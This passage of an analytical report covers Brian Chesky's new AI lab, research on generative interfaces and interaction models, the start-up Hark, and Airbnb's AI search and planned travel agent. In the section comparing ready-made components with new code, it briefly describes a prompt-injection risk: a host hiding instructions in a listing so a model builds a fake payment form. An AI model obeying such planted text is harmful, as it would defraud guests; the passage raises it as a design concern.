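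A separate lab would also be an odd way to fix weak AI at Airbnb. It would help only if Airbnb obtained the lab's technology, and no one reported such an arrangement in June. It could also take staff away from Airbnb. Dina reported in November that Al-Dahle was working for both the lab and Airbnb. She also reported that part of the lab's $7.1 million payment was for some of Airbnb's intellectual property, so Airbnb had evidently made something the lab wanted.

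Schaal's second question is harder to test, because it would fit almost any executive who started an AI company in 2026. But it matches how Chesky's views changed. He told CNBC that a year earlier people at Airbnb had been asking whether AI was good or bad for the company. By August he said, "I have so underestimated the impact of AI." Given that change and his long interest in interfaces, he might well have wanted a lab of his own without distrusting OpenAI or despairing of Airbnb.

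### A part-time founder known for close control

Chesky already had a demanding job. In June he was turning Airbnb into what Ghaffary and colleagues called a "do-it-all" travel app, with new services that he hoped would eventually bring in $1 billion or more a year. The Next Web asked whether a part-time founder could build a lab that mattered. It also quoted TechCrunch, which described Chesky as "known as a micromanager," a problem for whoever he hires to run the lab.

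The lab's chief executive may have plenty of freedom if Chesky is too busy to pay attention, but very little if Chesky brings his Airbnb habits with him. The worst case would be both at once, with Chesky absent for weeks and then overruling decisions that others have already acted on. Fortune wrote in August that he had never left founder mode, so he seems unlikely to be a silent investor in a company he controls.

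Close control may do more harm in research than in product design. Chesky can choose between two versions of a screen in an afternoon, but a researcher may need months of experiments and a large computing bill to find out whether a new training method works, with little to show along the way. A founder who constantly reviews the details could end that work too early. If the lab does concentrate on how people interact with AI, though, many of its decisions will be about design, where Chesky has more experience than most people who run AI labs.

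As an adviser to Altman, Chesky left the research to OpenAI, which suggests a way to divide the job. But that was easy because he had no authority there. At his own lab he can replace a chief executive who disagrees with him, so strong candidates will probably want to know in advance which decisions would be theirs.

### Researchers, investors and a chief executive

The lab also has to compete for researchers with much richer companies, which can offer higher pay and enough computing power to run more experiments. A small lab has a better chance of hiring them if it works on problems that large labs neglect and gives researchers more say over their work.

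It can also offer them early shares, which might multiply many times in value if the start-up succeeds. Shares in a company as large as Airbnb are much less likely to do that. This is another practical reason to keep the lab separate, and it would apply even if investors didn't object to Airbnb paying for it.

Chesky can afford to run a small lab for years. At the price he received for some of his Airbnb shares on December 1, his holding at the end of 2025 would be worth about $12 billion. The Next Web put Hark's latest funding round at $700 million, and Chesky could raise that much before tax by selling about 6% of those shares. Selling that many would reduce his votes at Airbnb, however, and a lab that trained large models could spend $700 million quickly.

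The December 1 sale was much smaller, at about $44 million, and nothing connects it to the lab. AktienCheck noted that it followed a trading plan set in advance.

Al-Dahle could make hiring easier, since he presumably knows many people from his years at Meta who have trained large models. He also seems to have been the only person besides Chesky publicly linked to the lab by early December. Chesky had not named him or anyone else as chief executive, and had not announced any outside investors.

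## Interfaces beyond the text chatbot: how they work and what tests found

By early December 2026 Chesky's lab had published no research, model or product, so outsiders can't describe its technology. But others have published a good deal on user interaction and design, the area Bloomberg's sources named. They have built and tested both screens that an AI model composes for a single request and voice models that listen while they talk. The results give some idea of what a new lab could add and how much a company can do with models it rents.

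### What typing is good for

Text chat works well when a request fits in a sentence and people would read the answer from top to bottom anyway. For example, a guest who asks whether a house allows dogs needs only a one-line answer. Chat also handles requests that designers didn't anticipate, and anyone who can send a text message already knows how to use it.

Comparing options through a text chatbot is harder. Suppose four friends going to a wedding have found 20 homes they could share. They care about price, number of beds, walking distance to the venue, guest rating, cancellation deadline and parking. That makes 120 values, far more than anyone can keep in mind. A chatbot that described each home in 40 words would send them 800 words, with the prices scattered throughout. If one friend then asked for places under $350 with parking, the chatbot would write another list and the first would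 scroll out of sight, and the other three might want to change something else.

A table helps, and chatbots can print one, but re-sorting it or changing the price limit usually takes another typed request. A better screen would show the homes on a map beside a table the friends could sort, with a price slider and a place for each person to mark favorites. Moving the slider to $350 might leave seven homes, or 42 values. Ordinary travel sites already offer much of this, but they don't have a column for the walk to this particular wedding because no designer knew anyone would want one.

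*The Keyhole Effect* (2026), on the failings of chat for data analysis, recommends a similar division of labor, in which people say what they want in words, then refine it with sliders and menus. A display that stays in place also lets them look back at facts instead of memorizing them. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research, adds that people tend to leave out details when they type, so the chatbot has to ask for them, often over several messages.

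### From a request to a working screen

Programs that generate screens existed before large language models. Earlier ones started from a formal description of the user's task and produced versions of the screen for different devices, according to *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026). A language model can instead start from an ordinary sentence. Some products already do part of this work. Vercel's v0 turns a written description into interface code, and Anthropic's Artifacts and OpenAI's Canvas open a workspace for documents and code beside the chat.

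For the wedding party, a generative interface could work like this:

1. The model turns the friends' message into a search, with a place, dates and the number of guests, and notes anything missing, such as a price limit.
2. It calls the travel company's search system, which returns records for 20 homes, and a map service, which returns the walking times.
3. It decides what the friends need on the screen. It can pick from a library of ready-made components, such as a map, a table and a slider, or write new code.
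4. It produces a structured description of the screen. This might specify a table with six columns tied to the 20 records, and a slider from $200 to $600 that hides every home above the chosen price. If the model writes code, the code takes the place of the description.
5. The app checks the description and draws the screen. It can fill in the prices straight from the company's database, so that the model has no chance to misquote them.
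6. The friends click. The app can respond to the slider instantly by itself. A click on "more like this" goes back to the model as new input, along with the home's identification number, and the process starts again.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, added a planning stage before the code. In their system the model first maps out the screens and the routes between them. It then defines each component as a finite state machine, a standard way to describe something that changes in response to events:

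*M* = (*S*, *E*, *δ*, *s*₀)

Here *S* is the set of states the component can be in, *E* the set of events that can happen to it, *δ* the rule that gives the next state for each state and event, and *s*₀ the state it starts in. For the wedding party, a home could be unmarked, shortlisted or ruled out. It starts unmarked, and tapping a heart changes it to shortlisted. With the rules written down, the model is less likely to leave out what a second tap should do.

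The model then writes several versions, scores them against criteria it wrote for that request, and reworks the best one until it scores 90 out of 100 or five rounds have passed. The reworking seems to have mattered more than the formal plan. A version that made only one attempt won 13% of comparisons against the full system when it used a plan in ordinary language, and 17% when it used a formal one. It won 31% when the researchers let it rework its screens.

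In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) at Google had the company's Gemini models write a complete web page in answer to each request. They gave the models long instructions and tools for search and image generation. Small programs then corrected common mistakes in the code.

### Ready-made components or new code

The choice in the third step has large consequences for a company that takes payments.

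| | Ready-made components | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Engineers test each component in advance | Nobody has tested the page before the user sees it |
| Speed | The model writes only a short description | Leviathan and colleagues often waited a minute or two for a page |
| Safety | The model can use only the actions that engineers have allowed | The app has to run unfamiliar code and keep it away from accounts and payment details |
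| Accessibility | Engineers can try every component with a screen reader | The model has to label every control correctly on every page |

Newly generated code has become much more reliable. Leviathan and colleagues tested Gemini models on requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. They found errors in 60% of the pages written by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29% of those by the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none of those by Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Errors still occurred occasionally outside that test.

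Speed has improved less. Showing the page in the browser while the model is still writing it cuts the wait by about half. Revising the page repeatedly, as Chen and colleagues did, took up to several minutes. A traveler might accept that wait for a page about the history of clocks, one of Google's examples, but probably not every time they change their travel dates.

The safety problem is worse for a marketplace, because strangers write much of its text. A dishonest host could hide instructions to the model in a home's description. A model free to write any code might then create a fake payment form. If the model could only use ready-made components, the payment button would always be the company's own, but the model could still put it beside the wrong home.

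Ready-made parts don't prevent bad design either. The system in *When Interfaces Speak* writes code that assembles standard buttons, menus and fields. When the researchers examined failures by four models on 300 tasks, they traced 52% to screens the user couldn't operate successfully and 44.5% to wrong values in the final action. One screen let the user choose only one item when the task required several. Another set a flight's cabin class to the wrong value and didn't let the user change it.

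A travel company could use both methods, with tested components for prices, dates and payment, and new code for unusual features such as a chart of walking times. Engineers would then have much less code to isolate and check.

### What people preferred

Most of the evidence that people like generative interfaces comes from asking them to compare two answers. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 write 100 test requests in ten subject areas, half of them short and half detailed. They paired a generative interface with a chat answer for each request, and three people from a pool of 428 judged each pair. The judges preferred the generative interface to Claude's chat answer in 84% of comparisons and preferred the chat answer in 12%. When the chat answer came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 30%.

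Part of that lead came from appearance. The judges preferred the look of the generative interface to GPT-4o's by 80% to 13%, but favored it by only 54% to 41% on how efficiently it would let them finish the task. The comparison with Claude was also slightly unfair to chat, because the researchers removed the document or small app that had come beside the text in about a quarter of Claude's answers.

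The generative interface's lead was smaller when the requests came from people. In a further study, 76 participants each supplied five requests of the kind they normally typed into a chatbot and compared the two answers themselves. The generative interface won 50.8% of the comparisons, tied 8.2% and lost 41.1%, or about 193 wins to 156 losses. Chen and colleagues took this as support for their main result, though it is much weaker support than the first test gave. This result is probably closer to what a company would find with its own customers.

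Chat did best on simple requests for instructions, where controls only got in the way, and on technical questions about AI, where the judges split evenly. For data analysis, 93.8% preferred the generative interface. None of the ten subject areas was travel, but choosing among 20 homes is more like analyzing data than asking for instructions, so travel may be one of the better uses for generative interfaces.

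Leviathan and colleagues found a similar preference. They used 92 requests from LMArena and showed each pair of answers to two people. Raters preferred Gemini's generated page 82.8% of the time and its ordinary formatted text 13.9% of the time. Raters also compared the generated pages with pages that freelance web developers had made for the same requests. They preferred the developers' pages in half of the comparisons and Gemini's in 35.3%, and had no preference in the rest.

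But the raters saw finished pages, so their ratings didn't reflect the minute or two that Gemini needed to generate them. In real use, people would have to wait, and some would have read the plain text and left by then.

Preference is also weak evidence of accuracy. Some of Chen and colleagues' judges called the generative interface more professional or credible even when they thought both answers were reasonable. The researchers warned that a polished screen could make people overconfident in wrong information. For example, a wrong cancellation deadline would probably look more official in a neat table than in a chat message.

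### Speed, effort and finished bookings

New interfaces have done less well in studies that timed people or checked their work. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues gave 73 undergraduates 16 website management tasks, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group used the program's ordinary menus and forms. A second group had an AI chat assistant beside the same screens, and a third had the same setup but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

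The third group averaged 5.7 clicks per task, against 10 for the group without an assistant. It took 46.6 seconds per task, compared with 48.2 for menus and forms and 51.9 for the group that could choose freely, but differences that small could easily be chance. Students varied widely in how often they used the assistant, even when told to use it, which is a reason for a travel company to keep its ordinary buttons after adding an agent.

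That study used fixed screens, so it compared chat with a conventional interface, not a generative one. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) comes closer to testing a generative interface. It introduces DOMSteer, which guides people through a page by changing the page itself, and compares it with a separate chat assistant. In DataVoyager, a program for exploring data through charts, people took an average of 192 seconds with DOMSteer and 260 with the assistant. An AI agent that did the whole task alone was faster than either.

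This is a problem for anyone starting a lab to improve interfaces, because when the user only wants the task done, the best screen may be a short confirmation at the end. Choosing a holiday home is different, because people have to find out what they like, and Chesky argues that most of them enjoy looking. An agent can't choose the right home for four friends who haven't agreed on one, but it could change their booking afterward, and few people would miss using screens to do that themselves.

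*When Interfaces Speak* tested actual transactions, though with software playing the customer. The researchers made 300 tasks from databases that included flights, hotels and shops, and deliberately left details out of each request. For instance, a customer might ask to change a flight without mentioning the new date. The AI system had to find the relevant records, get the missing details through a generated screen and carry out the change. It passed only if the database ended up exactly as it should.

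On average across nine models, the generative interface succeeded in at least one of three attempts 4.5 percentage points more often than smolagents, a text-based agent program. With two of the models, at least one text-based program did better than the generative interface. One of the two was the smallest model, which could hardly do the tasks by any method. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed only 36% of its attempts with a generative interface. The tasks were unusually vague, but that failure rate would be too high for a travel company's booking system.

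Human reviewers judged that 100 tasks would take an average of 1.2 rounds of dialogue with a generated screen, compared with 3.4 with text. One form can collect the dates, room type and number of guests together. But the researchers chose these tasks because the screens had worked in all three attempts, so the difference is an estimate of the saving when everything works.

### Interaction models

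A generative interface still waits for the user to finish a request. An interaction model takes in speech, text and video continuously, and can speak or write at the same time. In most commercial voice assistants, a separate program guesses when the speaker has finished, and only then does the main model begin to answer. In May 2026, *Interaction Models* announced a different design from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Every 200 milliseconds, the lab's model takes in a slice of sound and video and produces a slice of output. It can therefore interrupt, translate while someone is still speaking, or count push-ups out loud as it watches them. If the four friends argued about homes on a call, such a model could follow the conversation and change the map as they talked.

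A model that must respond every 200 milliseconds can't also spend minutes reasoning or searching the web, as The Decoder pointed out. So the lab paired it with a slower model that works in the background, and both share the conversation. The fast model keeps talking and brings in the slower one's results when they are ready. In the lab's tests, the fast model took 0.40 seconds to respond after a speaker finished, compared with 0.57 for the quickest rival, a version of Gemini. It scored 77.8 on a test of handling interruptions, background speech and people talking to someone else, compared with 54.3 for the best rival. On a test of following instructions in spoken conversation, it scored 43.4, below the 48.5 for OpenAI's voice model in its slowest, most careful setting. These tests show that the model has better timing, but they don't measure whether people get more done with it.

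An hour of conversation contains 18,000 slices, and the lab acknowledged that very long sessions were still a problem. The model also needs a good internet connection, and in May the lab's larger models were too slow to use this way. Semafor doubted that the idea would remain exclusive to Murati's lab, since the leading labs are improving their own voice models and could offer something similar. In July the lab released Inkling, a general model trained from scratch. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the lab promoted Inkling as easy to customize and acknowledged that stronger models existed.

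### Hark, a lab with a similar aim

The closest public comparison to Chesky's lab is Hark, which Brett Adcock founded to build a new interface for AI. Adcock also runs Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, and initially funded Hark with $100 million of his own money, according to Observer's *Flying Car Billionaire Brett Adcock Launches Startup to Build Personal A.I* (2026). He is chief executive of both companies, while Chesky reportedly plans to appoint someone else to lead his lab. In March 2026 Hark had about 45 employees, including Abidur Chowdhury, an industrial designer who had worked on the iPhone Air at Apple, and researchers from Meta. It had also arranged to use thousands of Nvidia chips. Adcock planned to release Hark's first models that summer and its own devices shortly afterward.

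By May he had raised more than $700 million for Hark from outside investors, at a $6 billion valuation that included the new money, according to Intel Capital's *Hark Raises $700M Series A at a $6B Valuation*. The investors received roughly 12% of the company. They included Nvidia and the investment arms of AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. All four companies make chips, so they could gain from the growth of AI devices even if Hark's shares do poorly. Hark's funding suggests that investors will pay a great deal for an interface company with no product on sale, which could help Chesky if he ever wants outside funding for his lab.

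In August, Mehta reported for TechCrunch on Handoff, Hark's agent for operating a computer. Hark said its model predicts the next action, such as a click or a key press at a particular place on the screen, whereas a language model predicts the next token. Hark also said Handoff was faster and much cheaper than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Speed and lower cost are practical reasons to train a specialized model, since an agent may need dozens of clicks to finish one errand.

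Hark released its main product, Hark Pro, on October 6. Chowdhury compared today's chatbots to the typed commands of early computers and said Hark wanted to build the equivalent of the graphical screen and the mouse. Wong (2026), in *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI*, found that Hark Pro was still mostly a text box, with cards that suggested tasks, such as checking in for a flight, and panels of information chosen for the user. In a demonstration, Handoff took several minutes to order a fish sandwich, which Wong could have done faster in the delivery company's app. Wong thought Handoff would be more useful for a longer search, such as finding a dentist who accepted the user's insurance.

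Gadget Flow's *First impressions* described Hark Pro as one continuous chat. Chowdhury explained that people already know how to talk to another person. That is a sensible defense of chat, but an odd one from a company that had raised $700 million partly by criticizing chat interfaces. Larger jobs, such as travel plans, go into separate projects so that flight details don't get lost among unrelated messages, much the same problem the wedding party had.

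Hark brought the assistant to Mac computers on October 30 (Vargas, 2026, *Hark's free AI assistant arrives on Mac to tackle the errands*). The devices are now due in 2027, with AT&T providing the mobile connection. Hark has released software quickly and may yet produce something less familiar. But so far people use its product mainly by typing, even though the lab is well funded and has its own models and an experienced Apple designer.

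### Does a better interface need a new model?

Google's experiment is the best argument for using existing models. Leviathan and colleagues used Gemini with instructions, tools and some software to correct mistakes, without training a model to design screens, and most people preferred the results to text. Chen and colleagues used an ordinary Claude model, and their planning and revision process beat a plain request to the same model for an interface by 75% to 17%. A good software team could do this kind of work without training a model.

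General models also keep getting better at generating interfaces. Leviathan and colleagues compared versions of their system using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 raised the score by 374 points, enough to win about 90% of comparisons. Replacing minimal instructions with the full set added only 57 points, enough to win about 58%. A company that rents its models gets the larger improvement, from the newer model, without paying for the training.

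*When Interfaces Speak* provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, one to find records and make bookings and the other to write the screens. Before training, the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 9% of the tasks. After training, the pair reached 58%. Claude Opus 5, a far larger model, reached 47% using the same software without special training.

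The researchers also tested the trained screen writer alone. They kept what Claude Opus 5 had found out about each task and replaced only its screen code with the trained model's. Claude Opus 5's average success rate rose from 31.6% to 40.3%, and four other models also improved. This suggests that general models had not fully learned to write usable screens. A small model also costs less to run and should answer faster.

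Training it took some care, because a program has to score a very large number of attempts. At first a language model gave each screen marks from 0 to 5 for working like a good example (*a*), having all the features it needed (*b*), correct code (*c*) and fit with the task (*d*):

reward = *g* × (0.35*a* + 0.35*b* + 0.15*c* + 0.15*d*) / 5

*g* is 1 if the screen passes basic checks and 0 if it doesn't. A screen with marks of 5, 5, 4 and 4 would earn 0.94 out of 1, even if its button sent the wrong dates. The researchers therefore had another model compare the scores with whether a simulated customer got the right booking, and they revised the scoring twice. A travel company would have an advantage here because it knows which real customers finished their bookings and which gave up.

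This favors extra training, which takes much less computation than making a new model. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, running a billion tokens through a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training a new model on 15 trillion tokens, with 12 billion parameters used per token as in Thinking Machines' model, would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴, roughly 45,000 times as many. The token counts are illustrative, and training by trial and error takes more computation than the formula suggests, but the gap would still be very large.

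Thinking Machines has a stronger case for starting from scratch. Its engineers argue that software wrapped around a turn-based model can only imitate conversation, because the model takes in nothing new while it is answering. They also expect hand-built additions to fall behind as models improve. Their argument is convincing for an assistant that has to interrupt or react to what it sees, but it hardly applies to a table of 20 homes, where the model can wait for a click.

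The Next Web described the space between the model and the user as the next place where a company could defend its position. The experiments offer only modest support for this idea, because good software on an existing model already produces screens that people like, and competitors can copy software. Extra training on records of what customers did would be harder to copy and could make today's systems faster and more reliable. For a lab interested in visual choices like travel, this training looks like a better first investment than a new general model. Continuous speech and video would justify the larger expense of a new model, but Chesky's lab would then compete with Thinking Machines, OpenAI and Google.

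## August to November 2026: Airbnb builds its own AI search and travel agent

Ghaffary and colleagues had reported that Chesky's lab might focus on user interaction and design. While he was setting it up, Airbnb was working on a very similar problem. In September the company released an AI search feature that took requests in ordinary language, and in November it announced a travel agent with a generative interface, planned for 2027. Airbnb was growing faster than it had in years, and Chesky attributed much of this to AI.

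### The August results

In 2025 Chesky told employees that AI was the only existential risk to Airbnb. In August 2026, on Airbnb's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he called AI "the best thing to ever happen to Airbnb." Revenue had risen 17% from a year earlier, to $3.6 billion. He told analysts that development time had fallen by "as much as 60%" on some key initiatives, a narrower claim than the one he made to CNBC. Nearly 45% of the support issues that started with the AI assistant were being resolved without a human, and support costs per booking had fallen about 16%.

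These are all Airbnb's own figures, and they measure speed and cost better than quality. The 60% is a best case from projects that Airbnb picked. As an example, Chesky said grocery delivery took eight or nine months to develop and airport pickups took about six weeks. But a team that has added one outside service to an app should be quicker with the next, even without AI.

Counts of features are even harder to interpret, because Airbnb's totals almost certainly cover different things. In September, Chesky said that Airbnb had released more than 600 features that year, according to Entrepreneur's *Airbnb's CEO Was Drowning in Meetings*. But for the whole third quarter, Airbnb counted just over 50 products and features, according to *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

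In November Chesky said that about 40% of support issues had ended without a human in the third quarter, up from a third in the second, according to MarketBeat's *Airbnb Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). The 40% covers all support issues, including those that never reached the assistant, according to Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026), so it isn't directly comparable with August's 45%, which covers only issues that started with the assistant. If both second-quarter figures are right, roughly three-quarters of issues started with the assistant that quarter (33 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.73). The later improvement could therefore have come from sending more people to the assistant, better answers, or both.

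It is also hard to tell how much of Airbnb's growth came from AI. Chesky gave AI credit on CNBC, but he told analysts that no single product or initiative explained the results. Airbnb had redesigned its login because as many as a few hundred thousand people a day were failing to get in. It had also been an official partner of the soccer World Cup and was letting more guests reserve a home and pay later. Nights and seats booked grew 16% in the third quarter. Mertz estimated that growth would have been about 13% without the pay-later option, MarketBeat reported.

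Airbnb was also spending more on AI. Mertz said the new forecast assumed a "material increase" for the year, but she raised the expected profit margin slightly because customer service was getting cheaper and Airbnb no longer needed to hire as quickly.

Chesky became less open about which models Airbnb used. In October 2025 he praised Qwen by name. In August he favored open-source models for consumer products but declined to name them, saying the information was becoming competitively sensitive, according to The City Weekly. The congressional letter about Qwen, which arrived between the two statements, may have been another reason. He also said that consumers "mostly do not need frontier models for most things." If he applies that view to his lab, it has little reason to compete with OpenAI on raw capability.

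Chesky was also using AI to change his own job. He told a travel conference in September that he had built an AI "brain" from company materials, including 18,000 presentations and 50,000 documents, and had cut his meetings in half. Fewer meetings would leave him more time for the lab.

### Why Chesky thinks consumer AI has lagged

On a Yahoo Finance podcast in August, Chesky argued that AI companies had focused heavily on products for businesses but made "very little progress on consumer AI," as ITPro's *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says companies need to start building useful AI* reported. He said people were still using AI mainly as interactive search. He expected a "renaissance" in consumer AI within two or three years, with interfaces that went beyond typing.

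His main statistic came from Y Combinator, where he is on the board. Of the 175 start-ups in a recent group, 159 sold to businesses. He thought founders had become "afraid" to build for consumers. The Next Web's *Airbnb's CEO says nobody builds AI for normal people* gave the more mundane explanation that businesses sign long contracts and put up with rough software, while consumers expect a good product for free. A count of start-ups is also a poor measure of what people use, since one product such as ChatGPT can reach more people than hundreds of small companies.

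On the August earnings call, Chesky had given much the same explanation as The Next Web, saying that many companies hadn't worked out how to make money from consumers because AI models are expensive to run. Airbnb has an advantage because it earns a fee when a search leads to a booking.

A rough calculation shows how large that advantage could be. In the third quarter, guests booked 155 million nights and seats for $27.7 billion, or about $179 each. At that price, a four-night booking would cost $716, and Airbnb would earn about $93 from it at its 2025 rate of 13 cents per dollar booked. If each AI search cost Airbnb five cents, a thousand searches would cost $50, and one extra booking would more than cover them. A free chatbot that answered the same thousand requests would have similar costs but earn no booking fee.

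This helps explain why Airbnb can afford to offer consumer AI, but it doesn't help a lab that has no bookings. Chesky's lab would have to charge users, sell advertising or license its technology to companies like Airbnb.

Chesky also confirmed on the podcast that an AI lab "exists" and declined to say more. He was probably talking about his own lab, which Bloomberg had reported on two months earlier, although The Next Web described it as Airbnb's.

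### Search in ordinary language

Airbnb began testing its AI search in August with a very small share of visitors. Chesky told analysts that the ordinary search box would remain the default, with a switch above it for anyone who wanted to try the new version. Most people use Airbnb only a few times a year and expect a box that asks for a location, so he thought it would take months to get them used to something else.

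The wider release came on September 30, starting in the US. According to Airbnb's *2026 fall update*, travelers can type or speak a request and search homes, experiences and services together. They can also search the filters by typing a word such as "baby," which brings up cribs, playgrounds, and children's books and toys. Search results include AI-written descriptions of each home's main features. Travelers can compare homes saved to a wishlist side by side, with AI summaries.

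In August Chesky had described a more personal version, in which AI would also write a home's highlights for each guest and answer questions on the home's page. A parent might see the crib first, and a remote worker might see the desk.

Chesky predicted that people who switched on AI search would book at a high rate. That wouldn't prove that the feature works, because people who try it may already be keener to book. If 4% of them booked, compared with 2% of other visitors, AI search might have caused all of the difference or none of it. To find out, Airbnb would have to offer the switch to a random half of its visitors and compare bookings by everyone in that half, including those who ignored the switch, with bookings by the other half.

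Analysts at the investment bank Raymond James said in November that early adoption was strongest among younger travelers, according to Morningstar. That doesn't show whether AI search leads to more bookings.

### Group planning and the future of apps

Chesky had complained that chatbots are designed for one person, and in October he told TechCrunch how Airbnb planned to address this. He wanted Airbnb to release "multiplayer" features within three to six months, according to Pplware's *Usa a Airbnb?*. These would let a group browse, compare homes and plan a trip together in the app in real time. Airbnb had taken a small step in that direction in September, when it let people connect with friends and see on a map where they had stayed or were going next.

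Much of this is ordinary software, since shared documents have kept several people's screens in sync for years. The harder part for an AI model is keeping track of who wants what. If one of the four wedding guests from the earlier example sets a limit of $350, the model shouldn't assume the other three agree. It should also point out when no home suits everyone.

Chesky also wanted to make Airbnb's app more like an agent, while keeping its photos, maps and visual browsing. He complained that chatbots show only a few options at a time and take too many exchanges to reach a result, so he wanted something between a chatbot and the existing app.

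He did not expect this to be the final form of online shopping. He thought Apple, Google or another company would need to create a new platform on which apps became agents that could work with one another and show richer interfaces. A traveler's personal agent might then request homes in Lisbon from Airbnb's agent and get back a map and photos to explore instead of a paragraph of text. Until such a platform existed, he expected people to use AI inside the apps they already had.

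That arrangement would suit Airbnb well, which would reach people who started their search elsewhere and still control how its homes appeared. A company that built such a platform might want more of that control, especially over payments and the order of results.

### The travel agent planned for 2027

In May 2026 Airbnb gave itself twelve months to catch the next wave of consumer AI, according to La Opinión's *Brian Chesky cuenta por qué Airbnb dejó atrás el lema “forget hotels”* (2026), an account of a discussion with Chesky in San Francisco. On November 5 the company said it would start releasing its travel agent in the first half of 2027, which roughly fits that schedule.

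The agent will have a library of hundreds of travel-specific interface components, such as maps and itineraries. It will choose and combine them in real time to suit each request, and Chesky called the result "a little bit like generative UI," Perez reported. Airbnb has therefore chosen ready-made components over new code, but its designers still have to make them work in unplanned combinations.

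Airbnb also wants the agent to help after booking by changing reservations, solving payment problems, handling refunds, rebooking guests and providing 24-hour safety support. The current assistant can change and cancel bookings, but rebooking is more complicated. If a host cancels the day before a trip, the agent has to find a similar home that is still free, work out who pays any difference in price, and make sure the guest agrees. A wrong refund or cancellation could do much more harm than a bad suggestion, which wastes a few seconds of the guest's time. Airbnb will have to decide which of these steps need a person's approval.

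The first version may not plan whole trips. Airbnb expects to add that ability over time, covering homes, hotels, services and experiences. Engadget noted that it was unclear whether guests could book Airbnb's other services through the agent at launch. Chesky's earlier AI plans ran late, so the 2027 date may slip too.

Airbnb is developing sponsored listings but has not worked out how advertising would fit into the agent, according to MarketBeat. Guests can easily skip a labeled advertisement in a list of 300 homes, but if the agent compares only three, one sponsored listing would take up a third of the comparison.

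### Can general agents handle travel?

Chesky presented Airbnb's agent as an alternative to general-purpose ones such as Instinct, from a start-up of the same name, and Meta's Muse. He told analysts that these were good at simple routine tasks, like reserving a restaurant table, but not at planning a trip. According to Pplware, he had also told TechCrunch that booking an Airbnb through Muse or Instinct "doesn't work very well."

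He may be right, but he is promoting a competing product, and his evidence was a survey about whether people enjoy planning trips, not a test of either agent. The closest evidence doesn't involve Muse or Instinct, but it suggests that general agents still struggle with transactions. Even the best model in *When Interfaces Speak* failed most of its tasks, and Hark's agent was slow to order a sandwich. Airbnb's agent will face many of the same difficulties.

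Airbnb has an advantage over outside agents because it has direct access to its own booking and payment systems. It argued that refunds and rebooking were things an outside agent "can't easily do on its own." But this advantage is partly Airbnb's choice, because it decides whether to offer outside agents an official connection. An agent that has to click through Airbnb's pages like a person will probably do worse than one with such a connection. If Airbnb offered one, general agents might become much better at booking its homes without any improvement in their models.

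Chesky's view of what travelers want has some survey support. In April 2026, only 8% of 5,700 travelers told Expedia they felt comfortable relying on AI platforms to plan a trip, according to Pplware. But Expedia has its own reasons to publicize that result, and travelers who distrust AI may not trust Airbnb's agent either.

Chesky's argument is weaker for trips where people don't enjoy browsing, and he told TechCrunch that people want to book flights quickly. In August, he had told analysts that hotels suit last-minute trips, short stays and business travel. People on those trips might gladly let a general agent pick a room near where they need to be. Hotels still account for less than 10% of the nights booked on Airbnb, but they were growing about three times as fast as homes. Airbnb is therefore expanding into the kind of travel where general agents threaten it most.

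### Does the agent use technology from Chesky's lab?

Perez, Engadget, MarketBeat and Mint's *Airbnb to launch AI travel agent in 2027* (2026) all described the agent without mentioning Chesky's lab or suggesting that the agent uses its technology. On the day it announced the agent, Airbnb disclosed that it may license the lab's technology, so it could add some to the agent later.

Airbnb could probably build a first version without the lab, because the open-source models Chesky favors may be good enough to choose among ready-made components.

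## November 2026: what Airbnb disclosed about the lab

On November 5, 2026, Airbnb gave the first official account of Chesky's lab in its 10-Q, a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The report covered the three months to September 30, but companies also use 10-Qs to describe important events since the end of the quarter. Dina reported that Airbnb and the lab had signed their deal in November, so it was at most five days old when Airbnb disclosed it. The lab's payment should therefore appear in Airbnb's fourth-quarter accounts.

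Airbnb also raised its growth forecast that day and approved up to $12 billion in share buybacks, and its shares rose 11% in after-hours trading, according to The Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026). Investors were probably reacting to the forecast, so the rise is poor evidence that they approved of the lab deal.

### What the lab paid for

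The lab paid Airbnb $7.1 million in cash. Dina described this as payment for some of Airbnb's intellectual property and for certain expenses, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times treated the whole sum as the price of the intellectual property. If, for example, $5 million of it covered expenses, the lab paid only $2.1 million for the intellectual property.

Airbnb has not identified the intellectual property it sold. That could mean patents, copyright in software and designs, trademarks, or trade secrets such as an unpublished method. A new AI lab might want the code for a prototype interface or a set of tools for testing models. It is also unclear whether the lab received any customer data, which would be valuable for training a model and much more sensitive than code.

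A seller normally has to stop using what it sold unless it keeps permission to use it. Airbnb gave up little if the lab bought a side project, but if the lab bought software that Airbnb's planned travel agent depends on, Airbnb would need the right to keep using it.

The payment for expenses suggests that Airbnb had spent money for the lab, perhaps on staff time, rented computers or lawyers. Airbnb may therefore have first paid some of the costs that Ali thought Chesky didn't want investors to see. Airbnb was right to ask for the money back. Outsiders can't check whether the lab repaid everything, and executives' time is especially easy to undercount.

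### Whether the price was fair

For Airbnb, $7.1 million is a tiny amount, about 0.15% of its third-quarter revenue of $4.87 billion. It is also close to what the company spent on product development on an average day in 2025.

But a payment can be small for Airbnb and still be too low. If the intellectual property was worth $50 million, Airbnb's shareholders lost almost $43 million on the sale, which would be a very bad deal even though it is less than 1% of one quarter's revenue. If the property was worth $3 million, Airbnb sold it for more than it was worth.

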